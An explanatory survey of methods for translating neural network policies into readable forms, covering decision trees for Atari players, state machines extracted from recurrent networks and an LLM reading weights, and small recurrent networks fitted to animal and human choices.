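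The approach also works beyond Atari. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model, write programs for 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for the larger GPT-5.2, which chose every move itself with a high reasoning setting. But GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with ties in the other eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

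Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, tested ten language models on 27 control tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The best, Claude Opus 5, wrote programs that averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO. Five of the ten models beat PPO, so the result depends heavily on which model writes the code. Each PPO network was trained only once, for at most a million steps, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

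Trained networks still do better than programs in some games. In a version of Tetris that uses only two of the pieces, an AI agent wrote a program that cleared more lines than a hand-coded policy (183.6) and the averages for two types of trained network (218.0 and 219.7). According to *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), it did not match the strongest networks, the best of which cleared 320 lines. But the program was limited to one second of computing time per game, and the networks had no stated limit.

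These programs are not translations of game-playing networks, because nobody trained a network on the game and then copied it. Zheng and colleagues call their method distillation, the usual term for training a small model to imitate a larger one, but their "teacher" is a language model that writes code from its general knowledge and from test results. Their method also differs from decompiling a program directly from a network's weights, which a later section covers.

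### Replacing a network or explaining it

The main objection to VIPER and to programs like Verma's is that they create a new player without explaining the original network. The method rewards a tree for choosing good moves or moves like the network's, but doesn't require the steps inside the tree to correspond to those inside the network. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their work as "replacing the DRL model with human readable source code" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning, the method that trained the network).

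The evidence supports the objection. The Atari Pong network takes screen images as input, while the tree takes a few numbers such as the ball's position and speed. Much of the network's computation must go into finding the ball, a step the tree can't describe. The paddle-swinging flaw was in the simplified Pong tree but not in the network it came from. Bastani and colleagues add that they couldn't know whether the network had other flaws, so the proof for the repaired tree doesn't carry over to the network. Anyone who used Verma's programs to predict how the networks would drive on new tracks would have expected the networks to finish, but they crashed.

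VIPER and DAgger produced trees of 769 and 7,967 nodes, respectively, from the same Pong network. Both trees got a perfect score of 21, so the score cannot show which of them, if either, resembles the network's own procedure.

One can answer this objection by deploying the tree itself and using the network only to train it. The tree then chooses the moves, so the path through it gives the real reason for each move, and anything proved about the tree holds for the player in use. This is enough if the goal is a safe and checkable player, as it was for Bastani and colleagues. It also fits Rudin's argument that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Deploying the tree doesn't help someone who needs to understand a network that is already in use and will stay in use.

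Deploying the tree or program has drawbacks too. Verma's programs were slower than the networks. A tree that needs the ball's position also needs a way to find the ball. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on readable policies often assumes a separate neural network does this, which leaves part of the player opaque.

The same work argues that VIPER's larger trees aren't really interpretable, because people can trace the rules behind a move but cannot do the tree's computations themselves. This seems too strong for single moves. The Pong tree has 384 questions, but Bastani and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of at most 16 in these comparisons, so choosing a move takes at most 16 simple questions, which a patient person can answer. Predicting how the tree will play in general is much harder. Even the simplified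 Pong tree, with 31 nodes, had a flaw that was found only when a computer checked every case.

A third approach applies trees to the inside of a network. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues studied small networks that control simulated robots. For each unit they examined, they trained a tree to predict its activation from the robot's physical state, such as joint angles and speeds. Each path through the tree describes a condition under which the unit responds in a particular way. In a network that made a simulated cheetah run, one unit's activation rose and fell with the phases of the stride. Another unit's activation peaked when the cheetah was at risk of losing its stride, for example when it began to flip forward.

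These trees can't replace the network, but they come closer to being faithful to it than a copy of its moves does, because they describe values the network computes. Each tree still only matches a unit's activations, and the layers below may compute them quite differently. A unit that tracks the stride might also have little effect on how the cheetah moves. Testing this would require ablating the unit and checking whether the running changes.

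## State machines recovered from networks that play repeated games

The trees in the previous section base each move only on the current situation. In a repeated game, a good strategy often also depends on earlier rounds, and a state machine is a simple way to describe such a strategy. Its current state records whatever matters about the earlier rounds. If each state has a fixed action, the machine is called a Moore machine.

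Tit-for-tat needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect". The machine starts in "cooperate". After every round it goes to the state that matches the opponent's last move. Three other well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma have the same two states and the same start, and differ only in how they move between the states:

| Strategy | After cooperating, if the opponent cooperated | After cooperating, if the opponent defected | After defecting, if the opponent cooperated | After defecting, if the opponent defected |
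| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Pavlov | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Alternator | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov make identical moves against an opponent who always cooperates. If the opponent defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, but the other two keep defecting. If the opponent defects twice in a row, Pavlov cooperates next and grim trigger defects. Recovering the machine behind an unknown player therefore requires seeing its moves after histories where the candidates' moves differ.

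### Networks with memory

The one-unit player from the first section received the opponent's last move as its input, so it needed no memory. A recurrent network has one. At each step it combines the new input with a list of numbers carried over from the step before:

new memory = f(old memory, input)

move = g(new memory)

A state machine works the same way, except that its memory can take only a few values. As *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a recurrent network on a real computer is already a finite-state machine, because the computer stores numbers to limited precision. But a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values. Extraction means finding a far smaller machine that behaves like the network.

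A small machine exists if many different histories leave the network with the same memory. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a separate state for every history and merges two states when the network's activations no longer differ between them, since the network can't respond differently to them afterwards. There is also a theoretical reason to expect small machines in some cases. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a language that some state machine can recognise must organise its memory to match that machine. ("Language" here means a set of strings of symbols, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.)

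In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues used this correspondence to extract machines by sorting a network's memory values into clusters and treating each cluster as a state. Choosing the clusters beforehand is difficult. If they are too coarse, one state covers situations in which the network behaves differently, and if they are too fine, the machine becomes enormous. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried cutting the range of each memory value in half, which gave 2⁵⁰ possible states for their smallest network. After 1,000 seconds the extracted machines were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states.

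### Learning a machine by queries

Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, to avoid choosing the clusters beforehand. L* learns an unknown state machine from a "teacher" that answers two types of query. A membership query requests the unknown machine's response to one input sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the two machines differ.

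Suppose a network plays tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. A membership query is a history of the opponent's moves, and the answer is the network's next move.

L* begins with the empty history and the two histories of length one. The network cooperates after all three, so L* proposes a machine with one state that always cooperates. The teacher returns the counterexample "defect, defect", after which the network defects. L* concludes that histories which looked the same can differ after one more defection, and it adds a column to its table to check for this:

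| Opponent's moves so far | Network's next move | Its next move if the opponent defects once more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | cooperate | cooperate |
| C | cooperate | cooperate |
| D | cooperate | defect |
| D, C | cooperate | cooperate |
| D, D | defect | defect |
| D, D, C | cooperate | cooperate |
| D, D, D | defect | defect |

The table's rows show three patterns, and each pattern becomes a state. The table also gives the transitions. For example, adding a cooperation to "D, D" gives a row that matches the row for "none", so the machine returns to its starting state. This second proposal is correct, and L* needed only eleven different histories to reach it.

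Running a trained network is enough to answer a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many histories to check. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by building a second, rougher machine from the network's memory, at first treating all memory values as a single state. Their program walks through this machine and L*'s machine in parallel. When the two conflict on a history, it runs the network on that history to see which is wrong. If L*'s machine is wrong, the history is a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, the program splits one of that machine's states in two and starts again.

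Every counterexample is thus a real difference between the proposed machine and the network. But the program can miss a difference, because the two machines can agree with each other and both differ from the network on some history that it never tried.

For networks that had learned one of seven simple, standard test languages, the method recovered the correct machine in under 2 seconds each time. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated machines, it recovered the exact machine that had produced the training data in 36.

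The method was also good at finding networks that had not learned the rule they seemed to follow. One network classified strings as valid or invalid email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random testing found no errors. But the method couldn't then describe the network. It ran out of time while improving a 134-state machine that did little better than chance on the training examples.

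Better testing can also change the machine that the method returns. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) refuted machines that other methods had extracted, using only the network's answers and a more thorough search for counterexamples. The same approach won a 2023 competition. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) report that one network in the competition seemed to have 8 states and the extracted machine was 100% accurate, but stronger testing produced a machine with 10 states. For another network they found no meaningful structure, however long the learner ran.

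### Forcing the memory into a few codes

L* treats the network as something to run, and only Weiss and colleagues' version of the equivalence check uses its memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, changed the memory itself so that it could hold only discrete codes. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
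2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the observations, that compress each recorded list of numbers into a code and then rebuild the list from the code. Every entry of a code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these small networks into the original, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code.
4. If the score drops, train the altered network to match the original's probabilities for each move.
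5. Run it again, list every code and transition that occurs, and use a standard algorithm to merge redundant states.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks with known answers. One could be solved from the current observation alone, one needed only memory because the observations carried no information, and one needed both. The method found the smallest correct machine in eleven of twelve runs.

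Koul and colleagues then applied the method to networks that play Atari games. A memory code with 64 entries has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but only about 380 occurred in Pong, and merging reduced them to three or four. The smallest Pong machine had three states, one per move, and the current observation alone determined the next state. The researchers concluded that the Pong network made no real use of its memory. The Bowling machine played a fixed sequence of moves that ended in a loop, whatever was on the screen.

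The translation was less accurate for two other games, including Breakout. The original Breakout network scored 773, but the networks with discrete codes scored between 377 and 423. The player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the altered network did not press it. The codes had lost information about this situation, which rarely came up in the recordings.

### Two accounts of one Pong player

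Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argued that merging states had hidden how these players worked. In Pong, merging had put frames that look quite different to a person into the same state. So they kept the large machine and only simplified its diagram, for example by drawing a long unbranched chain of states as one arrow.

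In one of their Pong machines, which had 384 states, this left a single point at which the next state depended on the screen. The machine reached that point once per round and then took one of three loops, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds. Danesh and colleagues removed all the branches but one, leaving a fixed series of moves that did not depend on the screen, and the player still scored a perfect 21.

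Koul and colleagues' machine for Pong therefore describes a player that reacts to the screen without using memory, while the pruned machine describes one that follows a memorised sequence without looking at the screen. Both get a perfect score. The machines' sizes suggest why both descriptions fit. The 384-state machine had 369 different observations, so most observations must have occurred at only one or two points in the game. In a game without randomness, the screen and the position in the sequence can then be predicted from each other. The merging algorithm also used only the recorded transitions, so it could combine states whose differences never showed up in the recorded games.

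The pruned machine isn't quite faithful to the network either, because the network did respond to the ball's position, although this made no difference to the score. Danesh and colleagues say they pruned to test whether observations mattered strategically, not to preserve the machine's exact behaviour. Ablating the network's memory or changing the screen in the middle of a game could show what the network itself relies on, because either would produce combinations of memory and screen that never occur in normal play.

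Pruning gave a different result on tasks with some randomness. A machine that balances a pole on a cart kept two decision points and moved right when the pole was falling to the right. A machine for landing a spacecraft kept 184 or 230 decision points, depending on the size of the codes, and was much harder to summarise.

### Writing a machine into a network

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) shows how to translate in the other direction, turning any state machine into the weights of a recurrent network. The network has one unit per state plus one for the output. The unit for the current state has an activation near 1, while the units for the other states stay near 0. All the weights are H, −H or 0 for some number H, and every bias is −H/2.

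For grim trigger, let C and D be the activations of the units for "cooperate" and "defect", and let σ be the logistic curve. When the opponent cooperates, the recipe gives

new C = σ(H × C − H/2)

new D = σ(H × D − H/2)

and when the opponent defects, it gives

new C = σ(−H × C − H/2)

new D = σ(H × C + H × D − H/2)

The network starts with C = 1 and D = 0. With H = 8, a defection changes D to 0.98 and C to almost 0. D then stays at about 0.98 and C at about 0.02 no matter how many cooperative rounds follow, so the network's state records the defection permanently.

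With H = 2, the same defection changes D to only 0.73. After four cooperative rounds D has fallen to 0.51 and C has risen to 0.47, and both end up at 0.5. The network has lost its state, although it played correctly at first. This machine requires H above 4.

Omlin and Giles proved that a large enough H keeps the states apart for inputs of any length. They tested a random machine with 100 states on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each, and the network made no errors once H was above 6.3. Like the H = 2 network, networks that learn a machine from examples often lose accuracy on long strings. A machine extracted from such a network can match it perfectly in short games but not in long ones.

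### A language model that reads the weights

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used networks that implement known strategies to test whether a language model can work out a strategy from the weights alone. Each network has 32 recurrent units and 1,218 weights: 96 from the three inputs to the units, 1,024 between the units, 64 from the units to the scores for the two moves, and 34 biases. The inputs give the opponent's last move and mark the first round, so the network must store anything older in its memory.

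Crayton produced the networks in three ways:

- **Compiled** networks come from a program that writes a state machine into the weights, in the tradition of Omlin and Giles. The structure of the machine is visible in the numbers.
- **Disguised** networks compute the same function as compiled ones, but with the units shuffled, rescaled and padded. Rescaling is harmless because these units use ReLU. If a unit's incoming weights and bias double, its output doubles, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.
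- **Trained** networks learned the strategy by gradient descent from example games.

Before using a network, Crayton checked its moves against the intended strategy on every sequence of opponent moves up to a set length, and dropped any network that failed.

The language model was deepseek-v4.1-flash-1017, a mid-size open model. It received the weights but could not run code, and it gave three independent replies for each case. It had four tasks. The identifying task was to report the network's move after each of the 15 possible histories of up to three rounds. The reading task was to write down the state machine that the network implements. The writing task was to produce an optimal policy from a game's payoffs and a description of the possible opponents. The repair task was to find and correct a planted fault in a network.

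| Task | Form of the answer | Successful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying | 15 moves | 34 of 36 |
| Reading | a state machine | 62 of 66 |
| Writing | a state machine, which a program then compiled | 20 of 20 |
| Writing | a list of the non-zero weights | 18 of 20 |
| Writing | every weight in full | 13 of 20 |
| Repair | changes to the weights | 4 of 18 |
| Repair | the shortest history after which the network plays wrongly | 5 of 18 |

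In the reading task, a reply counted as correct only if its machine made the same move as the network after every opponent sequence of up to ten rounds, a total of 2,047 histories including the empty one. If two state machines have at most 12 states in total and agree on all of these histories, they also agree on every longer one. Crayton also compared the machines directly, and 61 of the 62 correct ones were identical to the intended machine apart from how the states were numbered. One of the four failures was a 36-state machine for a strategy that needs two states.

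Disguising the weights made no measurable difference, so the model didn't depend on recognising the compiler's layout. On the six machines available in all three forms, it recovered the machine in 16 of 18 attempts from compiled weights, in all 18 from disguised weights and in all 18 from trained ones. In the identifying task, the only two wrong replies were about the same disguised network, and both listed the right moves shifted by one position.

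In 17 of the 20 writing cases, no well-known strategy was optimal. The model found an optimal state machine in all 17, so it could not simply have remembered a well-known one. It lost accuracy only when it had to write out the weights itself.

### Why repair failed

The networks in the repair task were optimal players with one output changed. Suppose a unit that is active in a certain state should add 10 to the score for cooperating and 0 to the score for defecting. The fault swaps the two numbers, so the network defects in that state. Crayton's correction changes both numbers back. The model typically changed only one, and deleting the wrong 10 without restoring the right one leaves the unit adding 0 to both scores.

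The wording of the task was part of the problem. The model may have taken the description of the network as "changed in one output" to mean that a single weight had changed. After Crayton reworded the task, the typical answer changed two entries, but only 2 of 18 replies repaired the network, compared with 4 before. That difference is too small to mean much, but the result suggests that the number of edits was not the main obstacle. The model also had to choose the right entries and values.

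Only two of the four successful repairs came from replies that had also located the fault. (Crayton writes that no reply repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, which fits these counts only if the other two replies gave no usable diagnosis.) All four repairs changed a single entry and produced an optimal policy different from the original, which counts as a repair because several policies can be equally good. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the fault.

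The low rate of diagnosis is more surprising than the low rate of repair. Diagnosis requires no editing of weights, only working out the best policy and the network's actual policy and comparing them. The model worked out the best policy perfectly in the writing task and the network's actual policy in 94% of replies in the reading task, but it named the first wrong move in only 5 of 18 replies. One possible reason is that the faulty networks, which were optimal players with up to 15 states, may have been harder to read because of their size than the strategies in the reading task. Another is that the model had to do everything in a single reply.

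The results are consistent with a model that can simulate a network step by step and write down the outcome, but has a much weaker grasp of which weights cause which moves. The model can write a correct state machine without that grasp, because the machine specifies which state follows which, not which of the 32 units hold the state. Repair requires the model to connect a line of the machine to particular numbers in the network, so it is a better test of faithfulness than matching moves, however many moves one checks.

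These networks are also hard to repair by other means. A search program that made small random changes to the six faulty networks and kept the improvements repaired none of them with 1,000 evaluations and one with 10,000.

### How far the result goes

Crayton tested only one language model and collected few replies. With 4 successes in 18, the true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 45%. Trained networks matter most for practical use, but only some of the 66 replies concern them. Training failed to reproduce the two largest machines exactly, so Crayton tested trained networks only for the six smaller ones, and the identifying task included none. Crayton also checked the networks only on games up to a fixed length, and a trained network could drift in longer games, as Omlin and Giles describe.

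*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models have also read larger networks, including ones that play video games. But *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a model did accurate arithmetic on individual weights while filling gaps in its overall interpretation with familiar patterns. Success on 1,218 weights may therefore not carry over to networks a thousand times larger.

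Crayton compared reading the weights with a simple search over state machines but not with L*, the comparison that would matter most. The search used the network's moves after a limited number of histories and was given the correct number of states. It recovered 5 of 8 machines with 16 histories and all 8 with 256. Crayton acknowledges that L* is a much stronger method and that the search only sets a minimum standard. In the example above, L* found tit-for-two-tats from eleven histories and one counterexample. For a network this small, a computer can try all 2,047 histories of up to ten rounds almost instantly, which gives L* a thorough equivalence check. Reading the weights would be more useful where nobody can run the network, or where it behaves differently only after a history that no one would think to try.

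## Decision strategies read from networks fitted to animal and human choices

Psychologists and neuroscientists record the choices of an animal or a person, train a recurrent network to predict each choice from the earlier ones, and interpret the trained network as an account of how that animal or person decides. This account can be wrong because the researchers misdescribe the network, or because the network predicts the choices well but works quite differently from the animal or person.

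Traditionally, researchers write models of choice by hand. Most of these models assume that the animal keeps an estimate of each option's value and adjusts it after every outcome. They have few parameters and are easy to interpret, but they contain only the ideas that the researcher thought of. Large networks usually predict choices better but are hard to interpret. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) sought a compromise by using networks with very few units, often one to four.

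### Tasks and fit

In the simplest task, called reversal learning, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options. For the monkeys in the study, one option paid out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, and these rates swapped without warning partway through each block of trials. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to its own place but sometimes to the other option's place, and the reward depends on the place. A harder version also reverses which option usually leads where. The human tasks had more options or a second choice.

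| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units in the best small networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 2 |
| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 67,009 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 2 |
| Two-stage | 10 mice | 133,974 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
| Two-stage with changing links | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 4 |
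| Three options with reversals | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5 to 20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5 to 20 |
| Two-stage with a second choice | 1,961 people | 200 each | 5 to 20 |

Ji-An and colleagues scored each model on trials kept out of training by averaging −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the subject's actual choice, so lower is better. Chance (p = 0.5) scores 0.69, and a model that always gives the actual choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22. For the animal tasks, the comparison included more than 30 classical models. A network had the best score in every animal data set, and a network with a given number of units beat every classical model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. The networks even beat models that make ideal use of full knowledge of the task, which suggests that the animals' behaviour was not optimal.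 The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvements were small.

A network can be more complex than a classical model with the same number of changing quantities. The networks with one or two units had about 40 to 80 weights, while a typical classical model has 2 to 10 adjustable parameters. The extra weights let a network update its memory in more complicated ways without increasing its memory capacity, and Ji-An and colleagues attribute the better fit to this flexibility.

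For the animals, adding more units soon stopped improving the fit. The number of units at that point serves as an estimate of how many quantities an animal keeps track of. The estimate can be too low if the data are scarce or one of the quantities changes very slowly, and too high if a network needs several units to represent one quantity.

### The preference-change plot

A one-unit network carries a single number from one trial to the next, so its whole strategy fits on one plot. The horizontal axis is the current preference L, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A:

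L = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

The network chooses A 50% of the time at L = 0, 73% at L = 1, and 95% at L = 3. The vertical axis shows the change in L after a trial, with a separate line for each type of event, such as "chose A and got a reward".

The standard learning rule shows what to expect. Let V be the value of A relative to B, on a scale from −1 to 1. After each trial the rule is

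V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is 1 after a reward from A, −1 after a reward from B, and 0 after no reward. The learning rate α is the share of the gap between r and V that one trial closes. The preference is L = βV, where β sets how strongly the value drives the choice. Multiplying the rule by β gives

change in L = α(βr − L)

This is a straight line with slope −α. With α = 0.3, β = 3, r = 1 and L = 1, the change is 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6. The preference rises to 1.6, and the probability of choosing A rises from 73% to 83%. Other starting points give:

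| Current preference L | Change after a reward from A | Change after no reward | Change after a reward from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Each line crosses zero at the preference where L would settle if the same event kept happening. Here those points are 3 for rewards from A, 0 for no reward, and −3 for rewards from B.

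A Bayesian player produces a different plot. This player knows that one option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and tracks the probability that A is currently the 70% option. No reward from A is then as informative as a reward from B, so those two events share a line, and nothing pulls the player towards indifference. A reward from A also changes L less when the player strongly favours B than when the player is undecided. Suppose L is 3 times the difference between the player's probabilities for A and for B. Leaving aside the small chance that the options have just swapped, a reward from A moves an undecided player's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.7, which raises L by 1.2. The same reward moves a probability of 0.02 to about 0.045, which raises L by only 0.15. Under the learning rule, by contrast, a reward from A has its largest effect when the preference for B is strongest.

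Ji-An and colleagues fitted a one-unit network to one monkey's choices, and its plot looked mostly like that of the learning rule. Unrewarded trials pulled the preference towards zero, and unexpected rewards changed it greatly.

### Bent and shifted lines

The network's plot also departed from the learning rule in ways that are easy to see once we know what the lines mean. The units in these networks update their memory by the formula

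new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × candidate

The learning rule is the special case in which z is always 1 − α and the candidate is the reward. The network's z and candidate can both depend on the current memory, so its lines can be curved.

A bent line means that the learning rate depends on the current preference. The rate at a given L is the change in L divided by the distance from L to the point where the line crosses zero. If the line for rewards from A crosses zero at L = 3 and the change at L = 1 is 0.6, the rate there is 0.6/2 = 0.3. If the change at L = −1 is 0.4, the rate there is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the network learns more slowly from a reward from A when it prefers B.

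Shifting a line up or down without changing its slope changes the preference at which L settles but not the learning rate. If L settles at 3 under repeated rewards from A and at −2 under repeated rewards from B, the network has a bias towards A that appears only when there are rewards. If the line for "chose A, no reward" lies above the line for "chose B, no reward", the network tends to repeat its last choice even though that choice earned nothing.

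The monkey's network had bent lines, unequal settling points, and no-reward lines that separated at strong preferences. Ji-An and colleagues report that none of their classical models had these features. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* reports a nonlinear learning rule in people, found by searching over equations, which gives some independent support for the bent lines.

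The plot describes the one-unit network completely, which is rare among the translations covered so far. But the network may simplify how the monkeys chose, since two units predicted their choices better than one. If a monkey tracked two quantities, the one-unit network would have to combine them, which could cause some of the bending.

### Rules that the classical models lacked

A two-unit network can hold a separate value for each option. In the network fitted to a monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the chosen option's value towards the other option's, whereas classical models with forgetting move values towards zero or a fixed average. An unrewarded choice can therefore raise the value of a poor option, an effect that researchers would be unlikely to write into a model by hand. For example, if the monkey chooses an option worth 0.2 while the other is worth 0.8, and the drift rate is 0.3,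 the chosen option's value rises to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38.

Ji-An and colleagues then tested this interpretation by adding the drift to an ordinary learning model. The new model predicted choices better than models with drift towards zero and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the drift accounts for most of what the network captured beyond the older models, because a wrong interpretation would probably not have improved a separate model.

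In the two-stage task, a rat may choose A, arrive at the place that B usually leads to, and find a reward there. A learner that credits its last choice will then prefer A, while one that uses its knowledge of which option leads where will prefer B. In the networks fitted to several rats and mice, this event instead moved the preference towards indifference. A suitable mixture of the two learners could produce this effect if their preferences cancelled out, but Ji-An and colleagues report that none of their classical models, which included mixtures, showed it. Animals that showed the effect more strongly also did better at the task (a correlation of 0.62).

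For networks with more than two units, the researchers approximate each line with the best-fitting straight line. For the standard learning rule above, this gives a constant of 0.9 and a slope of −0.3 after a reward from A. In the human task with four options, the approximations showed that a reward for one option sometimes lowered the values of the others. But the researchers interpreted networks with three or four units in this way, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best, so the interpreted networks miss part of what the data contain.

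The same plots can correct a mistake about which strategy a trained network uses. Earlier researchers had trained networks to earn rewards in the two-stage task. They concluded from how often the networks repeated a choice that the networks worked out each option's value from knowledge of where it leads, but other strategies can produce the same pattern. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit network of this kind, which earned 0.64 rewards per trial (guessing earns 0.5, and always knowing the better option earns 0.68). Its plot resembled the Bayesian player's but did not exactly match it. The same preference changed in slightly different ways depending on earlier events, so the network's memory held more than a single probability.

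### Networks that pay for memory

In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) made networks readable by penalizing the information they use instead of limiting their size. Their "disentangled" network has five memory variables, each updated by its own small network. Every number passes through a bottleneck before the network can use it. The bottleneck multiplies the number by m and adds random noise of size σ. With m = 0 and σ = 1 it outputs only noise and adds no penalty, but letting information through adds a penalty to the training error. Training therefore closes each bottleneck unless the information reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty. The bottlenecks that stay open show what the network remembers and what each memory depends on.

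Miller and colleagues first tried this on simulated players whose rules they knew. One player kept a value for each of two options, with α = 0.3 and β = 3, and updated only the value of the option it had just chosen. The trained network used two of its five memory variables, each of which changed mainly after choices of one option. A second simulated player kept a running average of all rewards and a single preference, updated by comparing each reward with that average. The network again used two variables. One was updated from rewards alone and the other from choices, rewards and the first variable, as in the player's own rule.

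With data from 20 rats choosing between two options, the disentangled networks predicted choices about as well as an unconstrained network and the best model that people had devised for those data. With the lowest penalty they did slightly better than the human model. But the size of the penalty also changed the strategy that the network appeared to show. For one rat, Miller and colleagues compared three settings:

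| Penalty on information | Memory variables in use | Apparent strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 1 | seeks rewards and repeats past choices, in a single rule |
| 0.01 | 2 | the same, plus a slower habit of repeating choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | the same, plus a very slow variable that changes how the other two update |

The rat made the same choices in all three cases. Networks trained with a smaller penalty generally predict better, but Miller and colleagues say a simpler network may be more useful for some purposes, and they recommend fitting several copies at several penalties. They leave open whether the slow variable's influence on the other two corresponds to anything in existing models. The best human model also has a slow component, but it affects only the choice.

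### Programs found by language-model search

Researchers can also find a readable model by searching over programs directly, without first fitting a network. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them. Each program models how a subject learns and chooses, with a few parameters that the researchers fit to the recorded choices. On data from people, rats and fruit flies doing a standard reward-learning task, the programs predicted each species' choices better than the best existing models.

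Because the final object is code, nobody has to interpret a network's weights, but the code can still be long or obscure. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread presenting the work, Castro describes a trade-off between accuracy and readability and explains that the team chose its final programs mostly for accuracy. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes DataDIVER, a successor that rewards programs for being short as well as accurate. Some of its programs made new predictions that held up when the researchers re-analysed existing data. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, provided the search did not use the predicted patterns to choose the program.

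*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* combines the approaches in a method called SPICE, which fits recurrent networks to behaviour as a step towards finding short equations. Ji-An and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by running an equation-finding program on their two-unit network, which returned the drift rule.

### Recovering known strategies and collecting enough trials

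Tests on simulated players, such as those Miller and colleagues ran, matter because a real animal's true strategy is unknown. Ji-An and colleagues simulated some players that used the learning rule and others that used Bayesian inference. Their networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the model that generated them, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as that model. Networks trained on different parts of one subject's data also made consistent predictions.

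These checks show that the methods can find strategies like those the researchers simulated, but not that the methods would find every strategy an animal might use. For example, one-unit networks of this type can only produce certain shapes of line, and Ji-An and colleagues had to give the network a separate set of weights for each event before one unit performed well on the animal data.

Scarce data are the main practical limit. Miller and colleagues used simulated players that each made 500,000 choices, in 1,000 sessions of 500 trials. Ji-An and colleagues found that small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject to beat the classical models. With fewer trials the networks did worse, because the data didn't constrain their weights enough. Animal experiments often collect enough trials, but each person in the human experiments completed only 150 to 200.

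To solve this, the researchers trained a larger "teacher" network of 20 units on all subjects together, with a label for each subject, and then trained a small "student" network for each individual. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than a record of choices. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 on one trial and 0.55 on another, the student learns the difference, even though the subject may have chosen A both times. For one mouse, the student needed only 350 trials to beat the best classical model, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000. However, a student's strategy depends partly on what other subjects did, so a person who behaves unlike everyone else and has made only 150 choices might be described as more typical than they are.

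### From the network to the animal

Even with unlimited trials, an animal's choices alone are not enough to determine how it makes them. With α = 0.3 and a starting value of 0, the rewards 1, 0, 1 move V to 0.3, then 0.21, then 0.447. A player with no running value could remember the last rewards and weight them by 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147, from newest to oldest, which also gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.147 = 0.447. If the list of rewards is long enough, the two players make each choice with the same probability on every trial, although one stores a single number and the other a list. A one-unit network fitted to either would give the same straight lines.

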